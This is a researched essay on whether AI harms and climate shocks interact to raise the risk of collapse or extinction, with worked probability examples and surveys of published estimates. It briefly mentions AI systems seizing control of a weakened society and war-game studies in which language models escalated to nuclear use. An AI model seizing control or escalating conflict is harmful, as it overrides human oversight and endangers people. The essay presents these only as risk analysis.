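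The argument then requires three claims. The first is that AI causes several distinct harms. Bales discusses seven: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages or employment, and the concentration of wealth and power. The second is that these harms interact, doing much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the combined damage is large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

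The second claim is the most important for climate change. Bales could have argued for it pair by pair, but he looks instead for harms that reduce society's capacity to deal with any problem at all. He finds four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality could turn people who feel shut out against the existing elite, and the unrest would weaken the state.
- Constant emergencies could exhaust public services, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
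- Rich people might barely notice the damage, because they can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, and so have little reason to use their power to stop it.
- Disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what the problem is.

Bales mainly describes three outcomes other than collapse. A few dictators, companies or superpowers might hold on to power indefinitely. Institutions might hand so many decisions to AI that people could no longer steer society. AI systems might seize control, which would be easier in a society that had lost the ability to resist. Of these, only an AI takeover leads directly to extinction.

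Bales says in a footnote that his list of harms is incomplete and that he doesn't discuss AI's climate impacts. In another footnote, he says that a society with less capacity would be more vulnerable to other potential catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war. A climate shock would be another example, but he doesn't develop the idea.

### Adding the climate shock

If the trigger in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario were a year of drought in several major farming regions instead of a cyberattack, the shock would no longer depend on what AI can do, and its frequency would be easier to estimate. Nobody knows the yearly chance of an AI-driven attack on the grids of three continents, but Tigchelaar estimates a 7% yearly chance of large losses in all four main maize exporters at 2°C of warming. The chance at 1.8°C would be somewhat lower. Such a loss is also much milder than a blackout across three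 continents, so it is a better test of the claim that a weakened society breaks under a shock that a sound one would survive.

A drought also gives more warning than a blackout, which stops water pumps within hours. A poor harvest becomes visible weeks or months before food runs short, and grain stores add to that time. Governments would have time to share grain, but in a world of rival blocs and fabricated media they might not trust one another's figures enough to do so. AI would then have made the food shortage worse by destroying that trust.

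Climate change would also weaken society before delivering the final shock. Heatwaves and floods would strain budgets and public patience throughout the years before 2040, alongside the harms from AI. If society then collapsed, it would be hard to tell how much of its weakness came from AI. This would blur Kasirzadeh's division between the harms that weaken society and the event that breaks it.

In Bales's model, society would be less able to cope with a drought. Ministries busy with cyberattacks would have fewer people to organise food imports, and rich households would barely notice higher bread prices. Bales also assumes that power stays spread out, so no single government could stop the others from banning grain exports.

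But Bales notes that extreme concentration of power could increase the capacity of some states while others lose theirs. A dictatorship with total surveillance might be very good at rationing grain, though it might also starve people it had no use for. China's government had firm control of the country from 1959 to 1961, when its policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions.

Neither philosopher includes damage to nature in the model. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) partly fill this gap in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*. They trace how conditions such as concentrated power and weak regulation lead, through mechanisms such as rebound effects, to environmental harms that include depleted resources and the loss of local knowledge. They also expect AI to weaken socio-ecological resilience, the ability of communities and the nature around them to recover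 together. For example, farmers who had relied on AI advice for years might have forgotten how to manage a drought without it. The paper's case studies, on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste, provide little basis for measuring these effects, because each draws on two interviews, which Schön and colleagues offer as illustrations, not primary evidence.

*Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries, crises, policrisis* (2025) presents a more formal model. Planetary boundaries are proposed safe limits for nine natural systems, such as the climate and fresh water. The model links them to political events through an interaction matrix, a grid of numbers for the strength of each link. It counts a world as more resilient when these numbers are close to zero, meaning that crises do little damage to nature. The combined argument about AI and climate depends on the reverse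 effect, that of a damaged climate on a society already in crisis.

### What interaction means

Bales's second claim can be written as a formula in which H is the expected harm in each of four versions of the world: with both AI's harms and the climate shock, with only AI's harms, with only the climate shock, and with neither.

Interaction = H(both) − H(AI only) − H(climate only) + H(neither)

The last term adds back the harm that would happen anyway, because the two subtractions remove it twice. If the result is zero, the dangers add up. If it is positive, each makes the other worse, and if it is negative, each offsets part of the other. Bales's claim requires a large positive result.

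The same formula works for the probability of collapse, as an invented example shows. A climate shock breaks a sound society with a probability of 1% and a weakened one with a probability of 5%. AI has a 20% chance of weakening society before the shock arrives. The total chance of collapse is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%.

Without AI it would be 1%, so AI adds 0.8 percentage points.

Whether those 0.8 points come from an interaction between climate change and AI depends on the chance that a weakened society would break without a climate shock. If that chance is zero, the interaction is 5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 4 points in the 20% of cases where AI has weakened society, which accounts for all of the 0.8 points. If the chance is 4%, the interaction is 5 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 0, and AI would have added the same 0.8 points in a stable climate. The total is 1.8% either way, so a high total can't show that climate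 change and AI make each other worse.

The total depends heavily on the 5%, which nobody has measured.

| Chance that the shock breaks a weakened society | Total chance of collapse | Part that AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (weakening makes no difference) | 1.0% | 0 points |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.2 points |
| 5% | 1.8% | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 4.8% | 3.8 points |
| 50% | 10.8% | 9.8 points |

With 2%, the combined danger is hardly worth separate study, but with 50% it is about ten times the danger from climate change alone. Historical evidence can't show which row is right, because there is no clear case of a climate disaster striking a society that AI had already weakened. Kasirzadeh describes calculating how smaller risks combine as an open problem and proposes computer simulations as a next step, but a simulation would need an estimate of the same missing number, or of the links that produce it.

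The example also assumes that the shock happens. If a shock that severe had a 50% chance of happening this century, the total would be 0.9%.

The calculation also leaves out any benefits from AI, as Bales does because he is studying how things could go badly wrong. Suppose that in the other 80% of cases AI made society so strong that no climate shock could break it. The total would then be 0.2 × 5% = 1%, the same as without AI. If the shock had only a 2% chance of breaking a weakened society, the same benefits would cut the total to 0.4%, and AI would make society safer overall. Leaving out the benefits therefore matters much more if the weakening is mild than if it is severe.

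### From collapse to extinction

Most collapses would not lead to extinction because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people live in scattered places and varied circumstances. If one collapse in a hundred ended in extinction, which is probably still too high, the 1.8% chance of collapse would imply a 0.018% chance of extinction, or about 1 in 5,600. AI's contribution would be 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500.

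This multiplication may understate the danger, because it treats recovery as unrelated to what caused the collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may serve both to prevent a disaster and to recover from it. A society that AI had weakened might thus be worse at both. If 3% of collapses in weakened societies ended in extinction, compared with 1% in sound ones, the total would be

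0.8 × 1% × 1% + 0.2 × 5% × 3% = 0.038%,

or about 1 in 2,600. That is twice the earlier figure, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from the cases where AI had weakened society. The interaction therefore matters more for extinction than for collapse, though the probability remains small.

Kasirzadeh's own endpoint is a collapse without recovery, which includes extinction but excludes collapses from which survivors rebuild. In the first calculation, its probability could be anywhere from 0.018% to 1.8%. Narrowing that range would require an estimate of how often survivors would rebuild.

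### Whether people would resist

People might resist the weakening of their society. Jedlička (2026) raises this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* against Kasirzadeh's account and the account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues, which he considers similar. He argues that both include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that slows it down. In his view, they treat technology as driving history while people look on, so society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

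Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811–1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already begun, with hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and strikes by creative workers demanding rules on its use. He expects it to grow, partly because the workers at risk now include skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

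People have resisted in the past, but his argument also depends on that resistance succeeding. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and power looms and threshing machines spread anyway.

His charge against Kasirzadeh is mostly right about her scenario but too sweeping about her model. In her scenario, citizens oppose surveillance and governments respond with more of it, so resistance makes things worse. But she also recognises negative feedback, which dampens disturbances. She writes that it may contain an escalating process up to some threshold, and that researchers still need to find the warning signs of that threshold.

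Jedlička doesn't discuss Bales, who mentions balancing effects but sets them aside. For example, a dramatic AI accident could lead to careful regulation, and a polycrisis could make people warier of a takeover. Leaving these out is legitimate in a study of how things could go wrong, but it means that neither model can give the probability that AI weakens society, which is 20% in the example.

Organised resistance could lower that probability. If protests, strikes and new laws halved it to 10%, the total chance of collapse would fall from 1.8% to 1.4%. Resistance to AI couldn't bring the total below 1%, because it doesn't prevent droughts. Campaigns for lower emissions do, but only over decades. Jedlička's objection is therefore weaker against a model that includes climate change.

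Resistance to AI can also weaken society. Jedlička expects a conflict, which he thinks could turn violent, between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or independence because of it. Even if strikes and riots slowed the spread of AI, they might leave society less able to survive a climate shock that caused a food shortage.

Some of the social processes Jedlička describes would make a food crisis worse. He illustrates how beliefs shape events with a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Families and governments create a similar reinforcing feedback, with or without AI, when they hoard grain because they expect others to.

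Climate shocks also set off balancing responses. High prices lead farmers to plant more, and aid and money from relatives abroad eased the Somali famine of 2011. These responses take months or years, so they work best if the next shock doesn't come too soon. If a society needs five years to recover, the chance of another severe shock during that time is about 5% when such shocks have a 1% chance each year, and about 30% when they have a 7% chance. Warming weakens Jedlička's case for self-correction because more frequent shocks leave less time for it.

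Climate change shows that societies sometimes correct themselves much more slowly than a danger grows. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 and renewable energy has since become cheap, yet greenhouse gas emissions are still at record levels. Jedlička includes climate change among the dangers that people recognised only after the technologies behind them had become entrenched. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of assuming that societies will escape the next trap because the surviving ones escaped earlier traps.

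Jedlička's best argument against a worldwide collapse is that AI is likely to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, because their laws and institutions differ. If AI had an independent 20% chance of weakening each of the three, the chance that all of them would be weak when the shock came would be 0.8% (0.2³). Sienicki and Sienicki describe the opposite possibility, in which essential institutions depend on the same models and infrastructure and so fail together. If the three regions always weakened together, the chance would be 20%. Different laws would give little protection if governments, banks and grain traders on every continent bought their AI from the same few companies.

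## Evidence for links between climate stress and AI disruption

Nobody has measured how much AI could increase the chance that a climate shock causes a society to collapse. Researchers have measured some smaller effects that could together make societies more vulnerable, and a few that would make them more resilient. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made an early case for studying these smaller effects. They proposed that existing AI could already be raising the chance of existential catastrophe from other causes, including climate change, even without human-level systems.

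Part of their case on climate change is that AI uses energy and helps companies find oil and gas. They cite a figure of 300 tonnes of CO2 for training a language model, but the figure comes from an unusually energy-intensive automated search for a model's design, not an ordinary training run. That much CO2 warms the planet by about a ten-billionth of a degree. AI's total emissions matter more than any single model's, but they are also small compared with the world's.

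Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument about information is more original. Social media and search engines use AI to choose what people see, and misleading or enraging content often holds attention best. Voters who disagree about whether the climate is in danger won't agree on a response, and polarised politicians will find it harder to pass laws of any kind. They add that an AI arms race could draw money and attention away from slower dangers, as some writers thought COVID-19 had drawn them away from climate change.

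They present these ideas as a diagram of arrows leading from AI to the main sources of existential risk. They offer no new data and deliberately say little about AI's benefits. Each arrow means that a route exists, but the risk it carries could be large or almost none. Testing a route requires evidence that AI has the effect and that the effect leaves people more exposed to heat, drought and hunger. Recent research offers much stronger evidence about AI's effects than about their consequences for the climate.

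### Lost jobs, lost taxes and the money to adapt

Governments get much of their revenue from taxes on wages. If AI replaced many workers, governments might collect less and have less to spend on sea walls, irrigation, grain reserves and disaster relief.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known evidence on jobs. It uses records from ADP, which processes pay for American employers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show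 no comparable gap.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, offer remote work as a rival explanation. Junior staff are harder to supervise and learn more slowly from a distance, so employers may prefer experienced people. The occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, are largely ones people can do from home, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they tested each explanation alone, a large increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from chance. According to Temple University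 (2026), the economist Joshua Mask similarly found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help do them, which remote work doesn't obviously explain. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data. They call their results descriptive, not causal. The two studies also measure different outcomes, and a firm can cut the junior share of its hires without employing fewer young people. An AI effect on young workers is plausible, but the evidence doesn't settle whether there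 is one.

Its effect on tax revenue is probably still tiny. About 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If two-fifths of them worked in the exposed occupations, the 19% gap would amount to roughly 1.1 million jobs, or 0.7% of all employment. The share of tax revenue lost would probably be smaller, because these workers earn less than average and many who missed out on an office job presumably found other work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread job displacement across the economy.

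Future losses could be larger, and public finances could suffer even if everyone stayed in work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of automation on government budgets in the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. For example, if a government takes 40% of wages and 20% of profits, and 5% of national income moves from wages to profits, its revenue falls by 1% of national income. In the paper's main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services. The economy grows by 12%, but the deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of value added (roughly, national income). Almost all of the rise comes from income moving to lightly taxed capital. Spending on health care, education and other public services keeps pace with demand, so it doesn't shrink as a share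 of the economy to offset the lost revenue.

The result depends on how much governments spend on public services. If they held services at today's level, the deficit would fall by 1.5 points. Services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the fiscal pressure, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. If foreign investors own a country's AI, the country cannot tax part of the income, and its deficit can rise even with services held at today's level. Bastani and colleagues leave out unemployment, which would add to the strain.

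American estimates are more optimistic about growth. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut US deficits by about 5% of GDP by 2036, although side effects such as longer lives could cancel more than half of the gain. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) gives four scenarios without probabilities. In the mildest, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and federal debt after thirty years is 39 percentage points of GDP below the 175% now projected. In the harshest, 6% of workers are displaced and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital, but the economy grows faster than in the mildest.

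Most of these models therefore describe a richer society that has trouble taxing its new wealth. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, conclude that governments will have to shift the main tax burden away from labour. The American think tank ITIF (2026) thinks this is premature, because most displaced workers will move to new occupations as they have before. A government could also fail to change its taxes in time and be short of money if a drought came in those years.

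The countries most exposed to drought are already short of money to adapt to climate change. The UN Environment Programme estimates that developing countries need $305 billion a year for adaptation. Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026) puts the amount they received from developed countries in 2024 at $28.2 billion. They spend about $50 billion of their own, according to Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* (2026), so the two sources together cover about 26% of the need. AI did not cause this gap. If budget trouble led rich countries to cut their contribution by a fifth, the share covered would fall to about 24%.

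Job losses in poor countries are a less likely route, because fewer people there do office work. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 26% of jobs in low-income countries, compared with 60% in rich ones. Down To Earth reports that low-income countries may need to spend around 4% of GDP on climate adaptation. Most could not afford that even without job losses from AI, so AI would at most slightly worsen an existing weakness.

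### Persuasion and support for climate policy

AI could also weaken societies by turning voters against the policies that would protect them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI system or a person. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

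AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Its advantage came largely from speed. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. People who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied.

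However, the effect had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again 5 to 10 months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If a campaign held one such AI conversation with a tenth of all voters, the remaining shift in average opinion would be about 0.2 points 5 to 10 months later. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the study didn't test that. Its participants were also paid to chat for a median of 14 minutes, whereas most voters would probably ignore a stranger's message.

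Fewer experiments deal with climate change. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes a simulation by Breum and colleagues in which one AI agent tried to change the mind of another that played a climate sceptic. Messages that expressed trust or support won over moderately stubborn sceptics in more than half of attempts. No humans took part, and the agents responded less to factual arguments than people tend to, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would react.

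AI persuasion can mislead people or correct false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) provides evidence of the first, but the climate experiments it cites use chatbots to reduce scepticism. If both sides of a climate debate had equally persuasive AI, their efforts might largely cancel out. The danger is greater if one side has much more money, or if AI companies decide which positions their systems will promote, a possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues raise.

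Fake images and rumours could do harm more quickly during a disaster. After Hurricane Helene hit the American southeast in 2024, false stories spread about the federal disaster agency, some with AI-generated pictures. The agency briefly changed how its staff worked in parts of North Carolina after reports of threats against them. Most of the rumours could have spread without AI, and aid continued.

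Public opinion would have to shift a lot to affect the climate itself. A ten-year delay in cutting emissions would add about 0.19°C of warming, and the effect of one conversation on voters lasts less than a year. Persuasion is more likely to matter for adaptation and emergency response, where a few months of distrust could lead to deaths. But the evidence covers effects on opinions and small donations, not on votes or evacuations.

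### Automated trading and food prices

Trading programs could turn a poor harvest into a price crisis, or cause a price crisis when there is no poor harvest, as in the earlier example of a mistaken forecast.

On 6 May 2010, an automated order to sell about $4 billion of contracts on American shares helped set off a fall that reached about 9% for the day, and prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues studied the trading records and found that high-speed traders did not start the crash but did make it worse. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have since simulated markets in which AI programs learn to trade by trial and error. The programs learned to avoid competing hard with one another, without any agreement, and prices reflected the true value of the assets less accurately.

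Grain prices respond strongly to small changes in supply because people are reluctant to cut back on staple foods. The economists Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated that when American ethanol rules diverted about 5% of the world's staple calories into fuel, food prices rose by 20 to 30%. At that ratio, if a forecasting error convinced traders that 2% of the harvest was missing, prices would rise by 8 to 12%, then fall again once the harvest came in.

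Three things limit the damage in grain markets. The main American exchange caps how far grain prices can move in a day, so a crash like the one in 2010 would take days instead of minutes. Governments regularly publish harvest estimates, which traders can use to check a forecast. Better AI forecasts should reduce pricing errors overall, as long as traders don't all use the same forecast.

Export bans and other government measures have been a larger proven cause of food price spikes than automated trading. Will Martin and Kym Anderson attributed 45% of the rise in world rice prices between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30% of the rise in wheat prices, to governments trying to shield their own consumers. Riots followed in many countries, and Haiti's prime minister lost his post. The hardship was severe, but no state collapsed because of it. To threaten whole societies, automated trading would have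 to cause a much worse crisis than that of 2008, at a time when food stocks were already low.

### Military AI in wars that climate stress has worsened

AI can find targets faster than human analysts and can guide cheap drones when an enemy jams their radio link. Both abilities make attacks easier and leave commanders less time to reconsider. If climate stress makes wars somewhat more likely, more wars will be fought with these weapons.

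The evidence on escalation comes mostly from simulations. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran war games in which language models controlled eight invented countries. All five models they tested tended to escalate, sometimes unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 95% of the crises, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons.

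These results are alarming, but they don't show how a real war would go. The models faced no real consequences, may have responded as if the exercise were fiction, and had far more authority than any known government gives to software. Rivera's games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis at all, so they didn't test how models would respond to a drought.

The experts whom Mach and colleagues interviewed gave a 13% chance that climate would substantially raise the risk of a civil conflict in a world 2°C warmer. If military AI made every war a fifth deadlier, then by a rough calculation the extra deaths in climate-influenced wars would be 2.6% of all war deaths (0.13 × 0.2), or about 4,000 a year at the 2024 level of roughly 160,000. That would be a serious loss of life, but far short of a global catastrophe.

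The calculation doesn't cover nuclear war, the only kind of war likely to kill on that scale. India and Pakistan are the most worrying case, because both have nuclear weapons and depend on rivers that warming is changing. In April 2025 India suspended the treaty under which they share the Indus, and in May they attacked each other with missiles and drones. But India acted after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, not because of a water shortage. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that an AI arms race between nuclear states could make a first strike more likely, but if they are right, it could do so without climate change.

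### Emergencies and hasty use of AI

Climate stress could also make AI more dangerous. A government facing a failed harvest or a flooded capital might let inadequately tested AI systems make decisions because the alternative was to do nothing. The closest evidence comes from the pandemic.

In 2020 Togo's government wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest citizens but had no register of who they were. Emily Aiken and colleagues helped it choose the recipients by using machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone records. Compared with the other options the government was considering, which selected people by where they lived, the system missed 4 to 21% fewer of the people who should have received money. It would have missed 9 to 35% more of them than a full national register. People without a phone could not receive the money. Going ahead without a register was reasonable, since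 compiling one would have taken too long for people who needed food.

England had a worse experience with a simpler program in 2020, when the government cancelled school exams and the exam regulator used a statistical formula to set grades. It lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it four days after the results came out. The mistake was easy to see and reverse because every student knew what grade to expect. A faulty program that allocated water between provinces might do more damage before anyone noticed.

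Both cases support the idea that emergencies lower the standard of testing, but neither involved climate stress or threatened the state. Rivalry between companies and between countries also pushes governments to adopt AI quickly, probably more strongly than climate stress does. The link would matter more if governments kept emergency systems in place after the emergency, as they sometimes do with surveillance powers, or if disasters came so often that there was no time to test systems between them.

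### Better forecasts, warnings and seeds

AI also helps people adapt to climate change. The clearest gains are in weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's GenCast, trained on decades of weather data, beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of 1,320 measures in tests of forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The European forecasting centre began running its own AI model in 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical storms, and said the model used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

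Despite these averages, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that AI models still did worse than conventional models, which calculate the physics of the atmosphere, at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. AI models learn from past weather and tend to underestimate events outside it. A warming climate produces more such events, so forecasters will need both kinds of model for some time.

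In poorer countries, the gain from AI may be largest where measuring stations are scarce. Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google trained a model to predict floods on rivers without gauges. Its five-day forecasts were about as reliable as the main existing global system's same-day estimates. In 2025 India's government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. An earlier trial of conventional forecasts in the Indian state of Telangana suggests how farmers might respond. Those who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted about a fifth less land, saving seed and fertiliser.

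Warnings save lives only if people can act on them. UN agencies report that disaster death rates are nearly six times higher in countries with limited early warning systems than in countries with good ones, though countries with limited systems also tend to have weaker housing and hospitals. Bangladesh cut its cyclone deaths from at least 300,000 in the 1970 storm to a few dozen or fewer in some recent ones, mostly with shelters, volunteers and radio. In Somalia, forecasters warned of a food crisis for almost a year before the famine of 2011, but donors and the armed groups in control failed to prevent it, so a more accurate forecast would have changed little.

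Machine learning can also speed up crop breeding. In genomic selection, a statistical model predicts from a plant's DNA how well it will grow, so breeders don't have to field-test every generation. Yoseph Beyene and colleagues used the method on African maize, and the resulting hybrids yielded about 7% more grain under drought than conventionally bred hybrids. If breeders could achieve the same gain in wheat and farmers could get the seed, it would offset about half of the average yield loss in a year of failed wheat harvests. New varieties typically take years to reach small farms.

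Lack of money limits these benefits, as it does the rest of adaptation, though forecasts are unusually cheap to share. The benefits are also better documented than most of the harms, but they aren't necessarily larger, because a good forecast is easier to measure than a slow loss of trust.

### Ratings of the links

The table rates two steps of each link separately. The first is what AI or climate stress does, and the second is how that would change a society's chance of surviving a climate shock. "Measured" means researchers observed real people, markets, crops or weather. "Modelled" means the result comes from a simulation or a calculation based on chosen assumptions, and "conjectured" means there is only an argument. Under the interaction formula, even a measured link is evidence that the two dangers make each other worse only if AI does more damage during a climate shock than it would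 without one.

| Link | First step | Effect on surviving a climate shock | Distance from collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss and tax revenue | Measured for young workers, with the cause in dispute; modelled for budgets | Conjectured | Very far: most models show a richer economy, and the adaptation gap existed before AI |
| Persuasion against climate policy | Measured for opinions in general | Conjectured | Very far: 1.9 points remained after 5 to 10 months |
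| Automated trading and food prices | Measured for shares; modelled for AI traders | Conjectured for grain | Far: export bans had large effects in 2008, and states survived |
| Military AI in climate-influenced wars | Modelled in war games | Conjectured | Far for civil wars; unknown for nuclear states |
| Hasty use of AI in emergencies | Measured in the pandemic | Conjectured | Far: the known errors were local or quickly reversed |
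| AI weather and flood forecasts | Measured | Conjectured, though measured for some farmers' choices | Reduces risk where people can act on warnings |
| Faster crop breeding | Measured in field trials | Conjectured | Reduces risk over years or decades |

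## Probability, timing and priority

Nobody has estimated the probability of extinction from those links, but several people and panels have estimated the chance that climate change or AI will end humanity. The figures for AI are mostly far higher than those for climate change, but they cover different outcomes and periods, and very few estimators considered how much one danger depends on the other.

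### Who estimated what

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are the most widely quoted. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. His estimates for individual risks were 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war. These are one philosopher's judgements, and Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Later writers often change what the figures mean. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) presents them as chances of human extinction, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction by 2100. Ord's definition also covers a collapse without recovery, and his century runs to about 2120. For slow dangers such as warming, he dated the catastrophe to when it becomes unavoidable, even if the deaths come later.

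The careers advice group 80,000 Hours, in its guide *Climate change*, judges warming to be hundreds of times less likely to cause extinction directly than dangers such as catastrophic pandemics. It expects most of the harm to come from warming making other problems worse, such as conflict between great powers. In 2022 the group guessed that climate change had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction by itself, and that its contribution to other dangers was at most ten times larger, or about 1 in 1,000. Hilton, who wrote the guide, discussed the risk through nuclear war online. He thought climate change would account for much less than 10% of the risk of such a war, and calculated that a 1% share would put the indirect risk under 1 in 100,000. He found that a bit small but consistent with his own estimate of 1 in 10,000.

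The forecasting company Good Judgment asked its superforecasters, people whose past predictions ranked in the top 1 to 2% of more than 100,000 participants, whether climate change will be a cause of human extinction. Its *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022) puts their combined probability at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2300. The public version of the question, Good Judgment Open's *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022), defines a cause as something necessary for the extinction but not necessarily sufficient. Under that definition, climate change would be a cause of extinction by nuclear war if the war would not have happened without warming.

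The combined estimates of 1% and 3% reflect a few worried forecasters, and perhaps rounding, more than the typical view. Nearly all the forecasts for 2100 lay between 0 and 1%, and the median within that group was 0.00055%, or about 1 in 180,000. For 2300, 21 of the 26 forecasters stayed at 1% or below, with a median of 0.05%, while one gave 55%. That one answer would add 2.1 percentage points to a simple average.

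The largest exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated and revised their predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The tournament included questions about future warming, but its list of extinction causes did not include human-caused climate change. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to less than half of their 1% total. Climate change might account for some of the rest, but medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total, so the gap can't be used to estimate the risk from climate change.

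Other figures cover AI alone or all causes together. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* reproduces a 2022 survey in which 738 AI researchers gave a median chance of 5% that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean chance of 5% for extinction or near-extinction from all causes by 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes about three percentage points of that to AI.

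In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risk covering the next 30 years, which RAND produced. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) cover six hazards but give no probability of extinction from either AI or climate change. They put the chance of more than 4°C of warming at under 1%, a forecast of temperature rather than deaths, and call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

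| Source | Who judged | Outcome | Period | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Its own researcher | Extinction | None given with the figures | 1 in 10,000 directly; up to 1 in 1,000 indirectly | Not covered |
| Good Judgment, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction with climate as a necessary cause | To 2100; to 2300 | 1%; 3% | Not asked |
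| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | No figure | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | No figure | 0.38% |
| Survey in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* | 738 AI researchers | Extremely bad long-run effect | No end date | Not asked | 5% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Site users | Extinction or near-extinction | To 2100 | No figure | About 3% |
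| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | RAND researchers | Global catastrophe and extinction | Next 30 years | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | "Deeply uncertain" |

### Why the figures don't line up

Only Ord's row supports a direct comparison, because only he estimates both risks on the same terms. He puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from climate change. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Ord's climate figure is too high, and a lower one would widen the gap. Kemp objects that Ord considered only whether the Earth would stay habitable, which might narrow it.

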